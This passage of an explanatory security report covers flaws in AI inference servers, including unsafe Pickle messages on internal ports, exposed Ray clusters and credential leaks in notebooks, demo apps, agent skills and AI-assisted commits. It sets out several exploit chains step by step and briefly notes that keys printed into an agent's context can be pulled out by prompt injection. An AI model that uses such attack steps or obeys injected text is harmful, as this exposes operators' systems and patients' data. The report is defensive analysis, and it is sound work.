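Sassaman and colleagues described the same problem with certificates. A safer design parses the link once and passes the resulting parts to the download code, which then never has to interpret the original text. Every loader also has to use the same function.

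### Valid input that still causes a fault

The JPEG 2000 images in the vLLM attack reassigned channels, which the format allows, and the example in the advisory was only 150 pixels wide. If the service allowed JPEG 2000, a check of file type and dimensions would have accepted them. Whoever wrote the validator would have needed to know that this decoder handled reassigned channels incorrectly. The validator could reject every file that reassigns channels, but only after someone had realised that the feature was risky.

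Some faults occur after the server decodes the input into numbers. GitLab's list describes an overflow in one of vLLM's GPU routines that could, under certain conditions, copy part or all of one user's answer into another's. In the hospital, this could put one patient's details in another patient's record, and checking the page images wouldn't prevent it.

### Fuzzing and memory-safe decoders

Fuzzing can find decoder faults before an attacker does, as the 2017 studies of OpenCV and other machine learning software showed. It suits faults like the video overflow, which makes a program write outside its memory. But a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss LMDeploy's SSRF flaw, because the server fetched the internal address without an error. Finding that flaw requires a test that checks whether the server contacts addresses it shouldn't.

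A decoder in a memory-safe language checks each position before writing to it. With those checks, the video and embedding flaws would probably have caused an error or a crash instead of letting an attacker run code. Safetensors, for example, had an overflow in its size calculation, but Rust's checks made a crash the likely result. The protection depends on leaving the checks on. Ollama is written in Go, which has similar checks, but it still leaked memory because its developers had used a feature that bypasses them.

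Memory safety wouldn't have stopped the other two flaws, in LMDeploy's image loader and vLLM's tool-call parser. Both were written in Python, which is already memory-safe, and the flaws lay in what the code was written to do.

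## Internal connections and management ports that outsiders can reach

The checks on images and links protect the service's public interface. A large model also needs connections between the machines that run it, and developers often left these connections unchecked because only trusted programs were supposed to use them. In several inference servers, an attacker who could reach such a connection could run commands by sending a single message.

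### Why a model runs on several machines

Some models are too large to run on one server. A model with 400 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 800 GB. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the operator has to divide the model between at least two servers. The servers then exchange intermediate results over internal connections for every piece of text the model generates.

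Another reason is speed. In the first stage of answering, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some operators give each stage its own machines, an arrangement called prefill-decode disaggregation, so that a long prompt doesn't hold up other users' answers.

The prefill machine then passes on its key-value cache, the numbers a model keeps for each token so that it doesn't have to read the prompt again. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 two-byte numbers per token. Each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, so a 10,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 3.3 GB. Because the transfer is so large, developers are reluctant to add anything that slows it, such as encryption. The machines also send each other short commands,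 such as to start a request or free some memory.

### How an internal port becomes reachable

A program that accepts connections has to choose which of its machine's addresses to listen on. If it listens on localhost (127.0.0.1), only programs on the same machine can connect. If it listens on an address in a private network, other machines on that network can connect too. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections from every network the machine belongs to, including the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the connection. A program that works across machines can't use localhost, and 0.0.0.0 is convenient because it works on any machine without further configuration.

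An operator can also expose a port despite choosing a private address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM component that passed messages to Pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. The component relied on PyTorch's TCPStore, which helps machines find one another. TCPStore listened on all interfaces whatever address the operator gave, and used that address only for outgoing connections. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround that forces TCPStore to listen on the private address.

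vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a system for sharing the key-value cache between machines, had two similar flaws within six weeks. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) records the first in March 2025, when Mooncake messages went straight to Pickle. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) records the second at the end of April, again with Pickle and with ports open on all interfaces. Version 0.8.5 fixed it.

### ShadowMQ

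Oligo Security, which sells software that detects such attacks, found the same mistake in inference servers from several companies and named it ShadowMQ. The servers used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. Its Python version has a method, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and rebuilds it with Pickle. The ports didn't require authentication, so anyone who could connect could send a Pickle message that ran commands.

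Oligo first noticed the method in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models. It then searched other projects and reported what it found:

| Project | CVE | Date | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced Pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default |
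| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender has a shared key (HMAC) |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced Pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | None | | Made an incomplete fix |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | | Made no fix |

A new default protects only the operators who use it. BeyondMachines, a security news site, describes the vLLM flaw as "not completely fixed". The flaws in the last two projects in the table had no CVE identifiers when Oligo published its account, so an operator who searched for known flaws by CVE number would have missed them.

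Oligo attributes the spread to developers copying files from one another. The evidence is strong for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo also traced Modular's code to vLLM and SGLang. It offers less evidence for Meta and NVIDIA. Since `recv_pyobj` is the easiest way to send a Python object over ZeroMQ, developers could have made this mistake independently. If so, searching for the method would find more of the vulnerable projects than tracing copied files would.

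### The same mistake in 2026

On 12 March 2026, CERT/CC published three new Pickle flaws in SGLang, found by Igor Stepansky of Orca Security. Two, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, affected optional features, one for generating images and other media and one for dividing work between machines. If either feature was on, an attacker who could reach its port could run code without logging in. The third, CVE-2026-3989, was in a script that replays saved requests after a crash, so an attacker had to get a malicious file onto the machine that ran the script. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

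The scheduler port in KTransformers, another program for running language models, had all the usual errors. It listened on all interfaces, required no login and passed messages to Pickle, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210*, a record from a company that tracks security threats. The flaw affected versions up to 0.5.3 and had no confirmed fix when OffSeq assessed it. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), a July record from Luxembourg's computer security centre, seems to cover the same flaw and links to a patch.

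LightLLM had the same flaw without using ZeroMQ. Its central machine for prefill-decode disaggregation received messages over WebSocket, a protocol that browsers also use, and VulnCheck's *LightLLM <= 1.1.0 PD Mode Unsafe Deserialization RCE* says that the machine passed these messages directly to Pickle. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) adds that operators couldn't choose localhost, the safest address to listen on, because LightLLM didn't allow it in this mode. A user had reported Pickle messages in another part of LightLLM in March 2025, and a project member replied that they would try to fix it soon. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) lists another critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM in September 2026.

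### LMDeploy checked the type too late

LMDeploy's developers did write a check for messages between machines, but it ran after the damage was done. The flaw, CVE-2026-76850, has a score of 9.3 in VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*. An attack would have gone as follows:

1. The attacker sends LMDeploy a web request to connect to another machine, and gives the address of a machine they control.
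2. LMDeploy connects to that machine and waits for a message.
3. The attacker's machine sends a Pickle message, and LMDeploy rebuilds it with `recv_pyobj`. Any code in the message runs at this point.
4. LMDeploy checks that the result is a request to free cache memory, the only type it expects here.

The fourth step would have rejected the attacker's object, but Pickle had already run the code. As with the SSRF flaw in LMDeploy's image loader, the server itself opened the connection to an address the attacker chose. A firewall that blocked only incoming connections to the ZeroMQ port therefore wouldn't have stopped the attack.

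According to Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026), the attack worked only if the operator had turned on disaggregated serving and LMDeploy was running without API keys, as it did by default. Version 0.16.0, released on 19 August 2026, replaced Pickle with JSON. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*, LMDeploy now checks each message against a schema and skips any that don't fit. It still decodes each message before checking it, but decoding JSON doesn't run code.

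The rest of this feature remained unsafe to expose after the fix. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy* (26 November 2026) describes another part that let anyone exhaust the server's memory without logging in.

### LMCache put Pickle inside a safer format

LMCache stores key-value caches so that several vLLM workers can share them. Its messages used MessagePack, the format that Modular had adopted to replace Pickle. MessagePack holds plain data such as numbers, text and lists, but developers can also define extension types with their own decoding code. LMCache's developers defined an extension type whose decoding code called Pickle.

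JFrog found the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, and published it on 7 October 2026. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server decoded the extension while reading a message's arguments, before checking the message's type. A reviewer who checked only which format the server used could easily have missed this. They would have had to look at how the server decoded every extension type.

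By default, LMCache's server listened only on localhost, and LMCache running inside a single vLLM process didn't open the port. However, the project's Kubernetes example made the server listen on all interfaces, and its official containers ran it as root. JFrog's 9.8 score applies to servers that other machines can reach, so it is fair for an installation that followed the example but would be misleading for a default one.

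The Hacker News reported that no fix existed, but the developers published one nine days later. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists 0.5.6 as the first safe version. That version removes Pickle, accepts only an allowlist of MessagePack types, changes the examples to listen on localhost and no longer runs the containers as root. The last two changes also limit the harm from undiscovered flaws.

### A memory error in llama.cpp

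Even without Pickle, an internal port is unsafe if the program behind it can write to the wrong part of memory. llama.cpp has an optional server that lets other machines use its memory and processors for part of a model's calculations. The server uses remote procedure calls (RPC), in which one program has another carry out an operation.

ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw in how this server copies tensors. The server normally checked that the destination was inside the memory set aside for it, but skipped the check if the destination tensor had no elements. An attacker could query the server for the addresses of its memory areas, send an empty tensor with a false address and make the server write there. This could crash the server or run the attacker's code. The flaw affected builds from b11450 until the fix in b12658.

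Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the fixed build came out on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw, and that nobody had reported an attack. The flaw was the third critical one in this component in about five weeks. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes a similar flaw from April, in which the server skipped its checks if the field identifying the memory area was zero. According to Lutra Security's August record, *ggml-org llama.cpp ggml-RPC Server ggml-rpc.cpp deserialize_tensor deserialization* (2026), the April fix left other fields unchecked and GitHub automatically closed the report for inactivity.

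llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and tells operators never to run it on an open network. That is a clear warning, and people who run llama.cpp on a single machine without this server aren't affected. But the server has no authentication, so an operator who follows the advice still has to trust every machine that can reach the port.

### Message authentication and what it proves

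NVIDIA's developers responded to ShadowMQ with HMAC, a way to check that a message came from someone who has a shared secret key. For a message m and a key K, the sender calculates a short tag:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The symbol ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are two fixed patterns. K is first padded to the hash function's block size. The second hash prevents an attack that works with some common hash functions, in which anyone who saw a single-hash tag could add text to the message and compute a valid tag for the longer message without knowing the key.

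The receiver calculates the tag for the message that arrived, compares it with the tag sent with it, and discards the message if they differ. It has to do this before decoding anything, or it would repeat LMDeploy's mistake. HMAC doesn't hide the message, and an attacker who copies a valid message can send it again unless each message also includes something like a serial number.

Mutual TLS protects the whole connection. The server presents a certificate to prove its identity, as in the ordinary TLS that secures websites, and the client presents one too. Mutual TLS also encrypts the connection, which matters for the hospital because a key-value cache contains information from the letters.

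Both methods verify who sent a message, but not whether the message is safe. If an attacker takes over one of two machines that share a key, they can send the other a malicious Pickle message with a valid tag. If the machines used JSON, the attacker would need another flaw to exploit. HMAC is therefore good at keeping outsiders out, but a data-only format such as JSON gives better protection against a compromised machine.

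The receiver also needs a way to identify which machines to trust. HOL argues that ZeroMQ's own authentication wouldn't have been enough for LMDeploy, because the server would have authenticated to whatever machine the attacker's request specified. The server would have needed a fixed list of partners, or certificates that only the operator could issue.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray is a framework for running programs across many machines. A user submits a job, which is ordinary code, and Ray runs it on the cluster. In November 2023, the security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported that anyone who could reach Ray's job submission service could submit a job, because Ray had no authentication (CVE-2023-48022).

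Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed four other reported flaws but not this one. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) described the reported issues as bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Anyscale considered Ray's security boundary to be outside the cluster and relied on operators to keep untrusted people off the network. It accepted that authentication could be a useful second layer and planned to add it later. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the flaw as disputed and notes that version 2.52.0 added optional authentication.

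A first wave of attacks on exposed clusters, later named ShadowRay, began in September 2023, before the CVE existed, and ran until March 2024, according to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo described in *ShadowRay 2.0* a new campaign that turned clusters into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) explains that the malware submitted jobs through exposed Ray dashboards and used each cluster to find and attack others. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole data and flooded other websites with traffic. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026), published by the security company TXOne, reports that several groups were exploiting the flaw by January 2026.

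VulnCheck also issued a CVE identifier for Ray 2.52.0 because that release's new authentication was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* shows that VulnCheck withdrew the identifier in December 2025, at MITRE's request, because it overlapped with the older CVE and because the default wasn't a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. The second reason implies that a vendor can keep an unsafe default out of the CVE list by documenting that it expects a trusted network.

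As Anyscale points out, Ray is meant to run submitted code, so repairing a parser would not solve the problem. Bishop Fox gave much the same practical advice as Anyscale, which was to put the cluster on an isolated network and control who can enter it. LMCache, by contrast, is a program for sharing cached numbers and has no need to run code from a message, so running such code is a fault even on a trusted network.

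However, the attacks show that many operators didn't follow the documentation. Anyscale could have changed the default once for everyone, whereas each operator had to notice the warning and act on it. Authentication by default requires a key for every machine and may break existing set-ups, but the botnet used computers whose owners presumably hadn't meant to share them.

The term "trusted network" also describes a real hospital's network poorly. If an attacker takes over the letter application through an emailed attachment, their code runs inside that network and can connect to any internal port the application can reach. Where vLLM runs on Ray, one unprotected port could also expose keys copied from the main server.

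### Counts of exposed servers

Search services such as Shodan and Censys try to connect to addresses across the internet and store the replies. Researchers then search for replies typical of a particular program. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports this way, by searching for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection. Some clearly belonged to inference servers, but many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, and the opening bytes don't show whether a program uses Pickle.

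Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026, and that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. The missing gate is a bad sign, but it doesn't mean that attackers could take over the other 98%. Some servers may show strangers a status page but require a key for anything else. Others may be empty, or honeypots like the one Sysdig set up.

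Counts of exposed installations of the same program also vary widely. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found 315 affected Ray hosts in March 2024. In November 2025, a notice from The Hacker News, stored by CIRCL (2025), reported over 230,000 exposed Ray servers, while Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* reported over 5,000 publicly accessible nodes. Growth might explain some of the difference from 2024, but not a 46-fold gap between two reports on the same campaign. Those reports probably counted different things, so none of these figures reliably estimates how many clusters an attacker could use.

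Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary just as widely. Cisco researchers found just over 1,100 in 2025, about 80% of which had no model on them, according to *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) by Tailscale, which sells private network connections. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a much higher count for February 2026, and SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* cites 175,000 from SentinelOne and Censys. Of those 175,000 servers, 48% offered tool calling, which can let a stranger do more than generate text.

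According to LeakIX, anyone can see the models on an exposed Ollama server, run them at the owner's expense and copy them elsewhere. Of the 12,000 exposed servers it found, 4,097 were at four large hosting companies. Hobbyists rent servers too, so this doesn't establish LeakIX's conclusion that these machines didn't belong to hobbyists.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* surveys servers that offer tools to AI applications. The researchers listed the tools each server declared without running them. The survey shows which tools the servers offer to strangers, but not whether the tools work or what data they return. Finding that out would mean using other people's computers without permission.

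These scans cannot detect a port that is reachable only from inside an organisation, so the hospital could be absent from every count and still have a ZeroMQ port open to all its staff computers. Its administrators can check by scanning the inference server from a staff computer, from the letter application's machine and from the internet. They can then block each source from the ports it does not need.

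## What counts as a secret, and where AI projects expose them

Closing ports doesn't protect a service that must stay open from an attacker with a valid password. Programs need passwords and keys, and developers often leave copies in files that other people can read. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from companies that sell tools for finding leaked secrets.

### Secrets, identities and permissions

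A secret works for whoever has it, unlike an identity (who or what is asking for access) or a permission (something that identity may do). The hospital's letter application logs in to the patient database with an account name, which is its identity, and a password, which is the secret. The database lets that account read and write records, which is its permission. An attacker who learns only the account name can't log in, but one who also learns the password can do everything the application can. Removing the account's permission to delete records would limit the harm from a leak, but the password would still be a secret.

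| Kind of secret | How it works | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A person or program sends it with an account name | The letter application's database password |
| API key | A program sends it with each request, and the provider bills the key's owner | The gateway's key for an outside model company |
| Token | A service issues it, often for limited uses or a limited time | The hub token that downloads the model |
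| Connection string | One line holds a database's address, account name and password | A settings file for the letter application |
| Private key | A program uses it to sign or decrypt data and never sends it | The key that signs the hospital's own models |

Scanners can easily recognise keys with a standard format, such as Hugging Face tokens, which begin with "hf_". GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) calls these "specific secrets". It calls passwords and other values without a standard format "generic secrets", which are harder to detect and usually impossible to test automatically. Okta's *Threat Research* also describes a secret as static if it stays the same for a long time, and shared if more than one person or place has it. An ordinary API key is often both static and shared.

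### Links, logs and prompts

Some secrets, such as signed storage links, don't look like passwords. Suppose a clinic uses one of these links to share a scanned letter. The clinic's software signs the file's name and an expiry time, then adds the signature to the web address. The storage service doesn't check who opens the link, so anyone who has it can get that one file until the link expires.

Secrets in web addresses can also end up in logs. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hugging Face adds an access token to the address of a private demo application. Common web servers log every address they receive, including the token. The token expires after 24 hours, so an old log entry may be harmless, but an API key in the same log could work for years.

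A user might also paste an API key into a prompt to ask why a program isn't working. The key is then stored in the chat history and perhaps in the logs of the gateway and the model provider. It has leaked to everyone who can read those copies, even if nobody misuses it. Gu and colleagues found 138 demo applications that logged keys and other credentials that visitors typed in.

A value can become a secret after its owner has published it. For over a decade, Google told developers that its API keys for services such as Maps weren't secrets and could go in public web pages. The keys mainly identified which project to bill. But if someone later turned on Google's Gemini models in the same project, any unrestricted key in that project also gave access to them. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon reports finding 2,863 such keys, some of them Google's own,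 in a November 2025 archive of public web pages. Anyone who copied one could run up charges and might be able to read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

Google first said this behaviour was intended, then accepted that it was a bug. Truffle Security, which employs Leon and makes a secret scanner, reports in *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) that Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. Google planned to replace its standard keys for Gemini entirely by September.

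### Code, notebooks and tool settings

Developers often write a key directly into source code to get a program working. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, keeps earlier versions, so a key deleted from the current version remains in the history. Anyone who makes a fork, a separate copy of the repository, copies the history too. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a deleted fork containing a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models at one AI company.

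A company that searches only its own repositories can miss leaks. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, an earlier scan, found that 56% of the secrets that affected companies were in employees' personal repositories. It also found more secrets in notebooks than in any other type of file. A notebook stores code and notes together with the code's output. If a developer loads a key safely from an environment variable and then displays the settings to check them, the notebook saves the key in its output. Git's ignore list can exclude a whole notebook, but it can't exclude only the output.

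Settings files for AI tools are a newer source of leaks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and each connection may need a credential. Many setup guides tell users to put the credential in a settings file, which they may then publish with the rest of the project. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when tested. Google API keys were the most common working secrets, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings.

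Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* examined the source code of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 48% recommended storing keys in a .env file, a plain-text list of settings. Trend Micro, which sells security software, considers this insecure. An attacker on the same machine can read the file, but a developer can tell Git to ignore it, so it is safer than putting keys in a file that Git tracks.

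### Container images and experiment trackers

A container image consists of layers, each recording a set of file changes. If one build step copies in a key and a later step deletes it, the key is no longer visible in the running container, but it remains in the earlier layer, and anyone who downloads the image can extract it.

GitGuardian scanned images in registries that their owners had left open to the internet. It found secrets in 18% of the images, and 15% of those secrets worked. These owners had already made one mistake, so the rate for all images may be lower. Images can also inherit secrets from the images they are built on. Gu and colleagues found a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate, a site for running models, in one of Replicate's official images and in the images of 76 other applications.

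Experiment trackers record the settings and results of training runs. A script that uploads all its settings can include a password. A leaked tracker key can also expose everything stored in the tracker. Wiz found that the company whose Hugging Face token had leaked had also exposed keys for the tracker Weights & Biases, and that these keys exposed training data for many private models. Leaks of Weights & Biases keys rose in 2025, by 114% according to GitGuardian's report and by 200% according to its separate article on AI secrets.

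### Demo applications on model hubs

Developers can publish demo applications on model hubs, which are web pages where visitors try out a model. Hugging Face calls them Spaces. Demo applications often need keys for other services, and their code is usually public. Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public applications, with data from September 2024 to December 2025: 938,602 from Hugging Face, 25,340 from Replicate and 8,604 from ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Container images were available for about 733,000 of the Hugging Face and Replicate applications.

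The group ran a scanner called KeySentinel on the text files in the code and images to find keys written into them. To find keys in logs, it used software that traced data through each program and flagged the application if a value read from a secret setting reached a command that prints or logs data. The researchers then checked a sample by hand, testing their own copies of applications where necessary. They don't report testing whether the keys in files still worked, so some may have been expired or fake.

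| What the group counted | Applications | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| In use on Hugging Face | 132,853 | 253,755 |
| In use on Replicate | 6,094 | 11,525 |
| Leaked in source code, Hugging Face | 3,209 | 2,934 |
| Leaked in source code, ModelScope | 191 | 197 |
| Leaked in container images, Hugging Face | Not given | 357 |
| Leaked in container images, Replicate | Not given | 393 |
| Possibly leaked in logs, Hugging Face | 936 flagged; 94 of 500 checked confirmed | Not given |
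| Leaked in logs, Replicate | None confirmed among 3,772 with logs | None confirmed |

Hugging Face publishes only the names of the 253,755 secrets in use on the site, so that anyone who copies an application knows which keys to supply. Their values stay private, so they are not leaks. The group found 3,418 different leaked tokens in the files of 4,846 applications, about 0.5% of the sample. The separate figures for code and images add up to more than 3,418, presumably because some tokens appeared in more than one place. The most common type was the RSA private key, with 662. Hugging Face itself scans code for secrets, but this evidently hadn't led the owners to remove these tokens.

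The study's summary describes the 936 flagged applications as credential leaks. Since the group confirmed leaks in only 94 of the 500 applications it checked, a better estimate is about 176. Many of the applications counted as false alarms logged only the first few characters of a key. Others logged the key only when a request failed. That could still expose the key, so the estimate may be slightly low.

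The software may also have missed many leaks. The group checked 100 high-risk applications that the software hadn't flagged, found two leaks in logs, and concluded that the software missed few. But 30,876 applications both used secrets and wrote logs. If 1% of those leaked a key unnoticed, there would be about 300 more leaks, well above the estimated 176.

These leaks matter because any Hugging Face user could read the logs of any public application. The website showed the log button only to the application's developer, but Hugging Face's API gave anyone a token that opened the log. Hugging Face removed its own tokens from logs but not other companies' keys. ModelScope avoided the problem by letting only owners read logs.

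The group also flagged 9,372 applications that logged what visitors typed. A language model sorted these applications by the names and labels of their input fields, and put 62 in a category for personal medical data. A doctor who tested such an application with a patient's letter could expose the letter to strangers, even if no key leaked.

### Agent skills

An agent skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an AI agent uses for a particular task, such as collecting data from websites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed these to 3,156 candidates. The group ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials, and three researchers reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed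 problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and attributed 437 to carelessness and 83 to malice.

Only 107 skills contained credentials that a developer had written into the files. Debugging output was a more common problem, found in 352 skills. Agent software gives the model whatever a script prints, so a printed key becomes part of the conversation, and an attacker can then try to extract it through prompt injection.

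Because the test credentials were fake, these results show that a skill would expose a user's key, not that it had exposed a real one. Of the 520 affected skills, 466 (89.6%) leaked something when run. The study's summary wrongly gives this figure as the share of leaked credentials that are "immediately exploitable". Hard-coded credentials remained in more than 50 forks after developers deleted them from the original repositories.

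### Leaks at leading AI companies

In November 2025, Wiz reported that 65% of the companies with a GitHub presence in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. Wiz's findings section excludes "the few without a GitHub presence" from the figure, and SecurityWeek described it correctly. Wiz's introduction suggests that the figure is a share of all 50 companies, and Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* reported it that way.

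The arithmetic supports the narrower reading, because 32 of 50 companies would be 64% and 33 would be 66%. Wiz doesn't say how many companies it excluded. If it excluded between one and four, the 65% represents 30 to 32 companies, or 60% to 64% of the full list.

Besides the companies' main repositories, Wiz searched full histories, deleted forks, automated build logs, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company with no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub still had a leak. A company counted as leaking if Wiz found even one working secret in this material, so the 65% figure doesn't measure how many secrets leaked or how serious most of them were. In an earlier scan, Wiz found secrets at about 20% of the organisations it checked, but it chose them differently and didn't aim for a systematic sample. Nearly half of the warnings Wiz sent to the AI 50 companies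 and others for this study never arrived or got no reply.

### AI keys and AI-written code on GitHub

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

The number of keys for AI services rose faster, by 81% to 1,275,105, or about 4.5% of the total. Growing use of these services probably explains much of the rise, but GitGuardian also improved its detection, adding 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. It reprocessed earlier years' data to keep its comparisons fair, but it also lists the new detectors among the reasons it now links more secrets to particular services.

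The most disputed figure comes from GitGuardian, which reports that 3.2% of the 2025 commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, concludes in an AI-generated explanation that the use of AI "has directly led to significant harm". GitGuardian warns against treating the difference as a simple failure of the tool.

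Commit size could explain most of it. From April 2025, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines on average. If every line is equally likely to contain a secret and an ordinary commit has a 1.5% chance of containing one, a commit twice as long has a 1 − 0.985² ≈ 3.0% chance.

Other research disagrees about whether AI-assisted commits are generally larger:

- *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared commits in the same repositories. Those by Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot changed more lines per file than human ones, but there was no clear difference for the coding tool Cursor.
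- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 34% of commits by the agent OpenHands added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of human commits. With only 41 and 58 commits in the samples, this difference could easily be chance.
- *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller and affected less of the project.

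GitGuardian's own measurement is the most relevant here, since it covers the commits in which it counted the secrets.

The type of code also matters. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that developers use AI mostly for tests, routine code and the glue code that connects programs, and still write most security-critical configuration themselves. Glue code often needs keys, so it could raise the leak rate of AI-assisted commits, but the human-written configuration would lower it. Developers' experience may also affect the rate. GitGuardian (2026) suggests that AI tools attract people with little security training, and according to its report page, 54% of active developers on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year.

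GitGuardian identifies Claude Code's commits by a line in the commit message that names it as co-author, so if a developer removes the line, the commit counts as human. GitGuardian's monthly figures are also hard to reconcile with its yearly figure of 3.2%. The monthly rate peaks in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits and falls to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, and this one should be well below it, because about a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December. The 3.2% must therefore come from a different count.

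Claude Code's commits probably leaked secrets more often in mid-2025, but GitGuardian's data don't show that the tool caused this, and the gap had closed by the end of the year. A fairer test would compare commits of similar size and purpose by the same developers. Chen and colleagues also blame coding assistants, because 72% of their cases of hard-coded credentials showed signs of AI-assisted development. But people who write skills for AI agents probably use AI for much of their code, and Chen and colleagues give no comparable figure for skills without leaks.

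### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many leaked secrets keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026. These percentages exclude secrets that had already stopped working when GitGuardian found them and those it couldn't test, such as most passwords. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of working secrets pose little risk, for example because they belong to test accounts.

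GitGuardian reports that 66% of the secrets leaked in 2023 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. Almost a quarter of the 2025 secrets had stopped working quickly, compared with just over a third of those from 2022. These are different groups of secrets, but the pattern suggests that owners who cancel a leaked key usually do so within about a year. A key that still works after that may keep working for many more years.

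Owners hesitate to cancel a key because they may not know which programs depend on it. GitGuardian analysed data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines, most of them build machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine.

If the hospital found its hub token in a published notebook, it would have to cancel the token on Hugging Face even if it deleted the notebook, because someone might already have copied the token. It would also have to give a new token to every program that used the old one, which could include the download program, the inference server and the build system.

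## How attackers steal credentials from AI gateways and build systems

Most of the leaks described so far began with an owner's mistake, such as saving a key in a notebook. Attackers can also break into a program that holds many credentials and take them all at once. AI gateways, build systems and orchestration tools (which run sequences of tasks on other systems) are good targets.

### Why credentials collect in these programs

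Each of these programs holds credentials because it acts on other systems for its users. A gateway keeps the model providers' keys and gives each team a virtual key that works only at the gateway and can be limited or canceled by an administrator. A leaked virtual key does less harm than a leaked provider key, but this arrangement puts all the provider keys in one place. An orchestration tool needs a login for every system its tasks use, and a build system needs permission to publish software.

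A thief with a model provider's key can use the provider's models at the key owner's expense. A thief who controls the gateway can also read the prompts sent through it, which in the hospital would include patients' letters. With a database connection string, a thief can read or change whatever the database account can. A token for publishing software can do the most damage, because the thief can publish a new version that runs malicious code on the machines of everyone who installs it, and those machines hold credentials too.

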